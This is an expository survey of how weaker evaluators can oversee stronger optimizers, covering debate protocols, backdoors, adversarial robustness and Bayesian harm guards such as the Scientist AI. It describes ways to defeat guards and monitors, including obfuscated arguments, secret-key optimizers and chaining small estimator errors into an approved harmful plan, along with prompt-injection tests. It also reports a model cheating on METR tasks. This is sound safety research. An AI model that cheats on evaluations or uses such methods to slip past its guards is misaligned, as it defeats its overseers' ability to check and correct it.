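Counting primes is an example of how debate can help a weaker judge. Suppose one debater claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must say how many lie in each half, and it answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The opponent objects to the second count, because there are only two primes in that half. The first debater must then split that half, and after four splits in total the dispute is about whether 15 is prime. The judge has done a few additions and one easy check. A debate about the number of primes among all numbers of up to 100 bits would take 100 splits.

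Irving and his co-authors compare levels of supervision to classes of problems. Working alone, a polynomial-time judge is limited to problems it can solve itself. With one adviser, it can decide problems whose solutions it can check. With two debaters, polynomially many turns and perfect play, it can decide every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of bits the judge needs to read from such a debate grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

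Perfect play assumes that the debaters have a lot of computing power. To choose the correct half to object to, the opponent must work out how many primes each half contains, which for 100-bit numbers takes about 2⁵⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. They describe the comparison with PSPACE as an analogy and don't expect trained models to reach PSPACE.

Their only experiment used handwritten digits, and the judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. Later experiments with human and language-model judges compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many errors with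 human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

### Honest debaters with limited computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues seek a debate that an honest side can win in polynomial time against a dishonest side with unlimited computation. In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of the computation behind its answer. The opponent picks one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the computation. If every step is right, no objection succeeds.

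The number of human judgements stays constant as the computation gets longer. This still holds when judgements vary between people, but the constant then depends on K, the sensitivity of the final answer to those judgements. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgements grows as K², so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even with K = 1, the published protocol samples about 20 million judgements to settle a disputed step.

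The debaters must also be able to write out an argument that a human could in principle check from beginning to end. An opponent that runs in polynomial time can save a polynomial-time judge time, but it doesn't extend what the judge could verify, because the judge could run the opponent's program itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that such a debate reduces to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees.

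### Flawed arguments that nobody can pin down

The original debate is meant to handle much longer arguments, which nobody writes out in full. Barnes and Christiano tested it with human debaters in *Debate update* (2020) and found that a dishonest debater could often win with an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

One example uses a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one half of this argument is wrong, but can't say which half without knowing something about the factors. Locating the smaller factor by repeated halving takes about 1,024 rounds, and if the honest debater guesses in each round, the probability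 that every guess is right is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

The honest debater can try to expose this by proving that the quick test is reliable. But that proof also has many steps, and the dishonest debater can reply that one of them must be wrong, without saying which. The judge sees two long arguments, and nearly every step it checks in either is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, because an argument about factors looks so different from a proof about a test. They found no such telltale difference in debates about physics problems.

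They also describe how to construct these arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer. After many rounds, the debater either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support its answer easily.

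Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only those arguments that the debaters have enough computation to check. In their analogy, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only claims in *MA*, the class of claims with a written proof that a randomised verifier can check efficiently. MA is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE.

### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

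*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover breaks its claim into q subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If the prover named the right direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. In early rounds, the error is the difference between the probability given to a claim and the probability implied by the estimates for its subclaims. In the last round, the estimate is compared with human judgement.

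Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

In general, the estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. This is outcome indistinguishability, with the prover supplying the tests. The estimator can again reach it by repeated correction, but the computation required grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim must have only a few subclaims.

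The guarantee for honest provers has two main assumptions:

- *Provability*: for nearly all questions, some available prover can correctly answer every subclaim that the decomposition may produce.
- *Stability*: if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ.

For example, suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. Overturning a random quarter of the supporting studies brings support down to one half, so there is no longer a majority. Each study changes with probability at most 1/4 and the conclusion changes with probability 1, so ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, overturning one of the 50 at random is enough, and ρ is 50. A proof that needs all of its q steps has a ρ of q.

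If a true claim has only unstable decompositions, the protocol rejects it. The estimator can still defeat false arguments that violate the assumptions, but only on average over questions and only once the prover's strategy is fixed. An honest prover's guaranteed average payoff also shrinks as debates get deeper. With d levels it is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about one in four million for ρ = 4 and d = 10, and the estimator must keep its errors below that size. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from defining stability with conditional probabilities.

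Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. The opponent either shows that the decomposition is too sensitive, in which case the first debater loses, or picks a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities. If the majority claim about the drug is false, at least a sixth of all the studies must be misreported, so a random pick from the two thirds that supposedly support it finds a misreported one at least a quarter of the time.

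With 99 subclaims per claim and five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. One debate reaches a false one with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to find a false claim 99% of the time. This holds for each individual question, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that about ρ^d queries are necessary if the protocol treats human judgement as a black box. An argument that repeatedly halves the search for a factor has ρ = 2 at each of about 1,024 levels, so the method is no better than checking everything. Doing better requires an assumption about the structure of human judgements.

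### Verifying what a learner has found

Barnes and Christiano note that debate suits knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning, while models also learn from patterns in data. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to research on supervising stronger systems.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies a verifier that needs a rule nearly as accurate as the best one in a given class. An untrusted prover proposes a rule. The verifier can measure that rule's accuracy on random examples, but it must also check that no other rule in the class is much more accurate.

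Claims about parities can be easy or hard to verify. Suppose the labels of random bit strings agree with some secret parity 90% of the time. Under the noisy parity assumption, the verifier can't efficiently find that parity, but if the prover names it, the verifier can confirm the 90% agreement with a few hundred examples. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so no other parity can match the labels more than 60% of the time, and the verifier knows that the named parity is the best match. But if the prover claims that no parity matches more than 52% of the labels, the verifier has nothing short to check.

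For functions that combine a limited number of parities, Goldwasser and colleagues give an interactive protocol in which the verifier needs only random examples, while the prover may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. For another class, however, they prove that verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for further classes where the verifier does better than it could by learning alone.

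### Verifying the training itself

A buyer can instead ask for a proof that the seller ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. A dishonest seller could still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the algorithm's random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors gives three ways to secure them. The buyer can supply the numbers, the seller can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. In the last case, each server can commit to a number between 0 and 1 before seeing the others, and the fractional part of the sum is random as long as one server is honest.

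For the random-feature classifier, the bank could draw the random vectors itself. Producing the proof of training still takes considerably more work than the training.

A more serious limit is that this covers only a buyer who knows which algorithm to run but lacks the computing power. If the buyer is paying for the seller's expertise, the seller also chooses the method, and a proof that the seller followed it doesn't rule out a flaw in the method. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that most work on verification is about whether a particular algorithm was executed correctly, not how good a given model is when its training is unknown.

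### When there is nobody to question

All these methods need a claim with a structure that the evaluator can check, such as a formula, a list of steps or an agreed training algorithm. They also need a stronger party that has to answer questions about the claim. An altered photograph comes with no explicit claim that a classifier could split into parts, and its sender is usually not available to answer questions.

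The evaluator could refuse every input that comes without a proof, but it would still have to specify what the proof should establish. This is possible for a claim like "This program never outputs a negative number", which has an exact meaning. No formula defines "This photograph shows a cat", so a proof would have to rest on human judgements, and a debate about it would need a second strong party willing to argue against the sender. The evaluator also needs the sender's cooperation, which a company buying software can make a condition of the sale. A spam filter can't, because most honest senders wouldn't know how to answer its questions.

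## Do computationally hard cases occur outside constructed examples?

Researchers designed the classification tasks that no efficient learner can solve specifically to be hard. Degwekar and colleagues also ask whether such tasks are likely to occur in practice. They start from their converse theorem, which shows that a one-way function can be built from any task that has an efficient robust classifier no efficient learner can find.

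The formal version concerns a task with two classes and has two conditions:

- some classifier labels at least 90% of the inputs in each class correctly under every permitted alteration;
- a single efficient attacker can alter inputs so that every classifier an efficient learner produces is right at most 60% of the time.

The proof compares attacked inputs from class 0 with attacked inputs from class 1. The robust classifier answers "class 1" on at least 90% of the class 1 inputs and at most 10% of the class 0 inputs, so the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 0.8. Efficient learners are right at most 60% of the time, so their advantage in telling the groups apart is at most 0.2. By a known result, two distributions give a one-way function if an efficient program can generate both and the square of the distance between them (here at least 0.64) exceeds the advantage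 of every efficient learner.

In outline, the function takes a class and some random choices and returns an attacked input from that class. It is easy to compute if the inputs and the attack are easy to generate. Inverting it would reveal the class of most attacked inputs, since few can be produced from both classes. No efficient learner can determine the class this reliably, so no efficient algorithm can invert the function.

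Some tasks come close to giving *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the keyholder can read it. Suppose a learner can generate new examples after seeing enough of them, as in the noisy-parity task. To send a secret bit, the sender generates an input of class 0 or class 1, runs the attack on it and sends the result. Only someone with the robust classifier can tell which class it came from. A full encryption system would also need a way to create the task and its robust classifier together, and Degwekar and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for tasks that occur naturally.

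They would be very surprised if one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption, arose from a natural task such as classifying images. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient learner can find it, and researchers haven't yet discovered the right algorithm.

The theorem doesn't prove this reading. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, and a hard natural task would be consistent with that belief. It would only be surprising if photographs happened to provide one. The theorem also assumes that an efficient program can generate the inputs, which is plausible for photographs but unproved.

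### Attackers the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires one efficient attack that defeats every classifier. In the constructed tasks, overwriting one bit or adding random noise is enough. Real attackers usually target one particular model, for example by following its gradients.

Degwekar and colleagues also consider a definition closer to practice, in which the attacker can query the classifier and must make it err at least 40% of the time. They do not know how to get one-way functions from this definition. For any T, a game-theoretic argument gives a single attacker that defeats every classifier running in time T or less, but the attacker's running time is some power of T, so it may run longer than the classifiers it defeats. A function that included this attack might be hard to invert only for algorithms faster than the function itself, whereas a one-way function must resist every efficient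 algorithm, including slower ones. The optimistic reading therefore doesn't apply to a bounded evaluator that faces a stronger optimizer.

Bogdanov and colleagues provide some evidence against the premise that cryptography is unlikely to arise by accident, because even honestly trained networks with a random compressing first layer can contain collisions that no efficient party can find. However, the hard problem there is finding two different inputs with almost the same output, not learning a robust classifier. The hardness comes from the first layer's random matrix regardless of the data, so it implies nothing about whether photographs are hard to classify robustly. The theorem also doesn't apply to most networks, because they adjust their first layer during training.

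### Robust accuracy and training compute

Image classification has the longest record of measurements. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The main defence is *adversarial training*, which uses an attack to alter the training images at every training step and trains the model on the results. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

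*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 reached 75.28%. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the best was 62.12% against changes of up to 4/255.

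The leaderboard is incomplete, since its newest model dates from 2024. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) cites a 2024 model that reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks of the same size. The model has about a billion parameters and was trained on about five billion examples, so scale still helps.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far scale can go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

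L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the model's loss, which measures its combined error on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The fitted formula helped them train more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, beat the previous record, set by a network with 267 million, by about one percentage point of robust accuracy with the same training computation. Their largest model set a new record of 73.71%. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors, while their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

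Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their best model failed under attack. By their criteria, 727 of these images no longer showed what the label said, and in 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people identified the same wrong object. If people classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%. With the 727 images removed, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

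Part of the shortfall is therefore a fault in the test, because no classifier should give the original label to an image that no longer shows the object. The human figure is rough, since the group was small and the attacks targeted the network, not people. Still, people outscored the model by about 17 points on the valid images, so classifiers more robust than the current ones seem possible.

This doesn't make the gap a case of computational hardness. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates one training method by a factor of almost a billion, and a better method could need far less. Hardness theorems describe how the computation required by any possible method grows with input size, but these experiments kept the images at one size. In the runs behind the formula, the networks also saw almost every image only once, so more data always meant more computation. The results therefore can't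 show whether a learner lacks data or computing power.

The converse theorem doesn't explain the gap either. It requires an attack that leaves every learned classifier close to guessing, which means about 10% accuracy with ten classes, far below 75%.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of these images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Some of this difference comes from architecture. When Bunzel compared each ImageNet model with an ordinary version of the same architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points. The ordinary model may be a reasonable choice for an evaluator that is rarely attacked.

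Scale also helps a little against alterations that don't come from a search. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against alterations including random noise, masks and changes of style. Ten times as much training data reduced the success rate of these attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more.

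### More computation for each answer

An evaluator can also use more computation on each input. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, language models that reason in writing before they answer. They varied how long the model reasoned and the attacker's effort, such as the length of the attacking text or the number of attempts. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

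In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, which the attacker had written. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. In another set, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output a certain word. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some, it rose at first, probably because the model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

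More reasoning did not reliably help the model when the rules were vague. An attacker seeking harmful information could often word a request so that answering it was not clearly forbidden. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot make up for a vague one.

This matches the difference between missing computation and missing information. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained everything the model needed, so its errors came from how it processed the prompt, and more processing removed them. In the tests with vague rules, the model lacked a definition of what to refuse. But the tests don't involve hardness in the cryptographic sense, because a moderate increase in computation was enough. The attackers were also limited. In one type of attack, another language model had at most 25 attempts.

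Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 *tokens*, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored an unrelated instruction in its data about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. Its success at keeping a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to their prompts, which told the models explicitly what to ignore or protect.

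The result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. Suppose each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing what the attacker wants. The chance that it appears somewhere is about 1% in 100 tokens but 80% in 16,000. In the instruction test, one model's reasoning stayed free of the unwanted instruction in about 90% of cases at first, but in below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This is less serious if only the final answer matters, but a leaked secret does harm wherever it appears. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use outside tools while it reasons.

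*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. It proposes that reasoning helps more when parts of the attacked input resemble the training data. Less robust models also benefited when the attacker was limited to smaller changes, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, extra reasoning lets a model apply what it has learned to somewhat unfamiliar inputs but does not replace the learning.

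### Losing to a weaker opponent

In Go, an optimizer trained with less computation than the evaluator has beaten it. The evaluator was KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human and combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

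The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the adversary easily. It steered KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. Typically, KataGo built a large ring-shaped group of stones and did not detect the threat of capture until it was too late to save the group. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other strong programs without a computer's help. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, so more computation per move was not a reliable defence.

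J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that, under some versions of the rules of Go, the time needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. But this does not explain KataGo's defeats, because human players do not make the same blunders. Judging these positions correctly takes little computation, but KataGo had not learned to do it.

The adversary had an advantage because it could practise against a fixed opponent and needed only one kind of position that KataGo misjudged, while KataGo had to be right about every kind an opponent could create. An optimizer can therefore defeat an evaluator that has more computation, even when no computationally hard problem is involved. The same may be true of many adversarial images, which take far less computation to find than the classifier took to train.

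Defending KataGo has nevertheless proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tests three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replacing its network with one of a different architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended version, mostly with other forms of the ring strategy.

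One would expect the three defences in Go to fail if a robust player existed but no efficient training method could find it. They would also fail if the methods were not good enough. Go suits defenders unusually well because its rules are exact, the true winner is clear at the end of every game, and a program can generate unlimited training data. The failure of these defences therefore makes it less likely that data is the main obstacle, but three defences are weak evidence about what all possible algorithms can do.

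### Exploits that people could recognise

An evaluator's score can also be badly wrong when the exploit is easy to identify. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tasks, ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

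This is a Goodhart failure, but METR could calculate the different estimates only because it had identified runs that involved cheating. It found those exploits by looking more closely at the runs, without having to solve a hard computational problem. The case is therefore not evidence that an optimizer produces undetectable flaws. It is not evidence against them either, because a run with an exploit that METR missed would count as an ordinary success in every version of the estimate.

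## Can a tractable Bayesian evaluator anticipate what a stronger optimizer finds?

An evaluator that knows an optimizer chose its inputs can treat that fact as evidence. To see how much this helps, suppose the optimizer has t steps to produce an input x, and the evaluator then has s < t steps to estimate x's true value V and decide whether to accept x. The evaluator knows the optimizer's program and objective, but not its random choices or any secret key it holds.

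An evaluator could succeed by making estimates that are right on average for the inputs it actually receives, or by making decisions nearly as good as those of an evaluator with the same knowledge and no time limit. A tractable evaluator can sometimes do the first without the second.

### Right on average, given enough time

Suppose one software supplier in ten is an optimizer. Half of an honest supplier's programs pass a company's twenty tests, and 98% of those that pass work on every input. The optimizer searches until it finds a program that passes, but that program always fails on some other input. Out of 1,000 submissions, 450 honest programs pass, of which 441 work, and all 100 of the optimizers' programs pass. A program that passes therefore works with probability 441/550, or about 80%. A company that expects 80% of passing programs to work is right on average, although it can't tell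 which ones are faulty.

The general rule is the *law of iterated expectations*. Let m(x) = E[V | X = x], where X is the input the evaluator receives, so that the probabilities already include the optimizer's selection. Then for every value c,

E[ V | m(X) = c ] = c.

This holds because m(x) is the average value of the input x, so inputs with m(x) = c are worth c on average. If an unbounded Bayesian with a correct model of the optimizer values an input at 0.8, such inputs are worth 0.8 on average, however hard the optimizer searched.

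A correct model has to include how the optimizer reacts to the evaluator. If the company starts to reject very short programs, the optimizer will pad its programs, and the company's old probabilities will be wrong.

An evaluator with a limited budget may be unable to calculate m(x), because it must condition on the whole input. This can be infeasible on typical evidence even when the evaluator knows the prior exactly. The law still holds for any summary T(x) that the evaluator can compute, so E[V | T(X)] is also right on average. In the software example, the summary is whether the program passes, and the evaluator can calculate the expected value with one division.

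In general, though, the evaluator must find out how often the optimizer's inputs with a given summary are bad. It can do this directly by running the optimizer, which takes t steps. An approximate posterior doesn't solve this problem, because its estimate is usually not the conditional expectation of V given any information, so the law doesn't apply.

The evaluator therefore needs another source for the average, such as a record of past outcomes or an argument about what the optimizer can do. Such an argument can be easy to find. For example, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without predicting any moves.

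### Good and bad inputs that look the same

Suppose good inputs come from one distribution and bad inputs from another, and no test that runs in about s steps can separate them with an advantage above δ. Let a(x) be the probability that the evaluator accepts x. Then

| E[ a(x) | x is good ] − E[ a(x) | x is bad ] | ≤ δ,

because the evaluator's decision is itself a test. The same limit applies to its estimates of value if they lie between 0 and 1. The evaluator may give different inputs different estimates, but its average estimate for good inputs will be almost the same as for bad ones. It can do no better than value every input at the average of the mixture.

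This argument depends only on the evaluator's running time, so neither a better prior nor knowledge of the optimizer's program helps. The outputs of a pseudorandom generator look random even to someone who has its code but not its seed.

### Pricing a risk without recognising it

An evaluator that can't recognise bad inputs may still know how common they are. Suppose it scores 1 for accepting a good input, −100 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for refusing. If a fraction β of inputs is bad, accepting every input scores an average of (1 − β) − 100β = 1 − 101β. Accepting is therefore better than refusing only if fewer than 1 in 101 inputs are bad.

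If no test the evaluator can run has an advantage above δ, the evaluator can earn at most 100βδ per input more than the better of accepting everything and refusing everything. Suppose that half the inputs are bad, that the bad ones come from a generator with a 50-bit seed, and that the evaluator can try 2⁴⁰ seeds. It recognises about one bad input in 1,000, which saves it 0.05 per input compared with accepting everything. If it accepted the rest, it would still lose about 49 per input, so it should refuse every input and earn nothing. If it could try all 2⁵⁰ seeds, it would earn 0.5 per input.

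The evaluator also has to know that bad inputs are common among the inputs it receives. If it assumes that 0.5% are bad, it expects to earn about 0.5 per input and accepts. If an optimizer then steers it to only bad inputs, it loses 100 on each, or 100,000 over 1,000 inputs, instead of gaining the 495 it expected.

An evaluator that models the optimizer's steering avoids this. Suppose a fraction r of inputs come from an optimizer that sends only bad ones, and 0.5% of the rest are bad. Accepting everything stops being worthwhile once r exceeds about 0.49%, or one input in 203. Beyond that point the evaluator refuses every input and loses an expected payoff of about 0.5 on each honest one, because it anticipates the risk correctly but can't tell which inputs carry it.

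### The most cautious plausible theory

The average harm across theories can be low even when the true theory predicts a disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore study a guard that looks for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guard checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if that theory gives too high a probability of harm.

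To decide which theories are plausible, the guard ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 5%. The guard keeps the first three. If the first two give an action a 1% chance of causing harm, the third 20% and the fourth 90%, the probability-weighted average over all four is 4.3%, but the guard uses 20%, the highest estimate among the theories it kept.

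The theorem requires the prior probability of the true theory to be above zero and α to be less than δ times that prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard's estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which never rises on average as evidence arrives. The probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the reciprocal never gets that high, the posterior stays above δ times the prior, which is more than α, so the theory stays on the list.

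The bound holds for every action at once, so it also holds for actions chosen by an optimizer with unlimited computation. In contrast, a multicalibrated predictor's guarantee weakens as the optimizer selects a smaller share of the population.

This takes the guard extra computation. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The list can then contain nearly 1,400 theories, even if the top one has a probability of one half. If the true theory is one of 2¹⁰⁰ that were equally likely at the start, the list can include every theory the evidence hasn't ruled out. Bengio and colleagues write that approximating this list is much harder than approximating the posterior. The guard also has to search the list for the most pessimistic theory each time the agent proposes an action, and if the search misses that theory, the bound may fail.

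Suppose each theory is a key for a pseudorandom function F, and an action x is harmful if F(x) = 1. An unbounded guard could work out the key from past outcomes and so know exactly which actions are harmful. An efficient guard can't, so it can be sure it isn't underestimating the risk only by assuming that every action is harmful and blocking them all.

The 2024 paper also tests how much reward an agent loses when its guard is cautious. In a simulated game, an agent chose among ten arms of a slot machine that exploded and ended the game if it paid out too much. Over 10,000 games, a guard with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values of α in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged over the theories. A computer could check all 1,024 theories, so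 the experiment didn't test how hard the search is.

Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, including how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Must the guard match what it guards?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI*, a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories about the world, and a neural network estimates answers to questions by averaging over those theories. As a guard, the system would estimate the chance that another AI's action violates some plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that chance was too high.

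The 2025 paper describes exact averaging as infeasible. The network would train on examples generated from the system's own theories, so computing power, not the amount of data, would limit its accuracy. With more computation, its answers should converge to the exact ones. Until then, the guard would estimate its own error and use a stricter threshold.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could miss a whole cluster of good theories. They compare the problem to searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which can't guarantee finding them all without visiting every spot. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would not help against an optimizer with a secret key, because no scientist has proposed that key as a theory.

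The convergence guarantee is also weaker against an optimizer, because it applies to a fixed question as computation grows, and an optimizer can choose the question after the guard's budget is fixed. Using a generator with a longer seed takes the optimizer almost no extra computation and can make the answer too hard for the guard to compute within its budget.

The 2025 paper requires the guard to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get round it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that a filter can miss harmful inputs if it uses much less computation than the model it guards. They also ask why anyone would use the untrusted model if the guard has to match it.

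A guard with the same computing budget as the agent can repeat any search the agent made, so the agent can't win just by searching longer. But matching the agent's budget isn't always enough. An optimizer with a secret key can defeat a guard with far more hardware, and the Go program KataGo lost to an adversary trained with less computation.

An evaluator weaker than the optimizer can be enough when a bad input has a short proof that it is bad, or when the optimizer has to answer the evaluator's questions, as in an interactive proof.

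Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later set out the formal safety case for the Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Few predictors do this by chance, and the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

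The guarantee applies to the exact posterior. The 2026 paper does not cover deliberately adversarial questions or the corrections needed for finite computation. It proposes handling approximation error by adding safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. For example, if the predictor's estimate is always within 0.005 of the exact posterior, a guard that must keep the risk below 1 in 101 can accept any action with an estimate below 0.0049. But the paper assumes only that the error is small on most questions, and an optimizer can search for the exceptions.

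Even if an honest predictor's errors are random, an optimizer can also combine them to get a harmful plan approved. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates the harm of one question in a million, at random, and a harmful plan needs five such errors to be approved, one at each step. A plan fixed in advance gets all five with probability 10⁻³⁰. But if the optimizer can word each step in a billion ways, about 1,000 wordings of each step will pass.

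### Coherence with limited time

An evaluator may seem irrational if it assigns odds to a question its information already settles. By the usual standard, a person's probabilities are *coherent* if no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Nobody can meet this standard, because it requires anyone who knows a 2,048-bit product of two primes to be certain of the last digit of its smaller factor, which the product determines.

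Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) proposed a weaker requirement than logical omniscience. Hacking noted that someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. He suggested counting as possible for a person anything they don't know to be false. An evaluator that can't factor a product of two large primes may then give a probability of ¼ to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 as the last digit of a prime factor.

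In *Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality* (1971), the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximisation of expected utility from what he called rationality of type II, which also takes into account the time and effort spent on the calculation.

In the accept-or-refuse example, Good's rule assigns a value to computation. A perfect test for bad inputs is worth 100β per input when the evaluator would otherwise accept everything, and 1 − β when it would otherwise refuse everything. Its value is highest, at about 0.99, when 1 in 101 inputs is bad. So if trying all 2⁵⁰ seeds would reduce the payoff by more than 0.99 per input, it is rational to refuse without testing.

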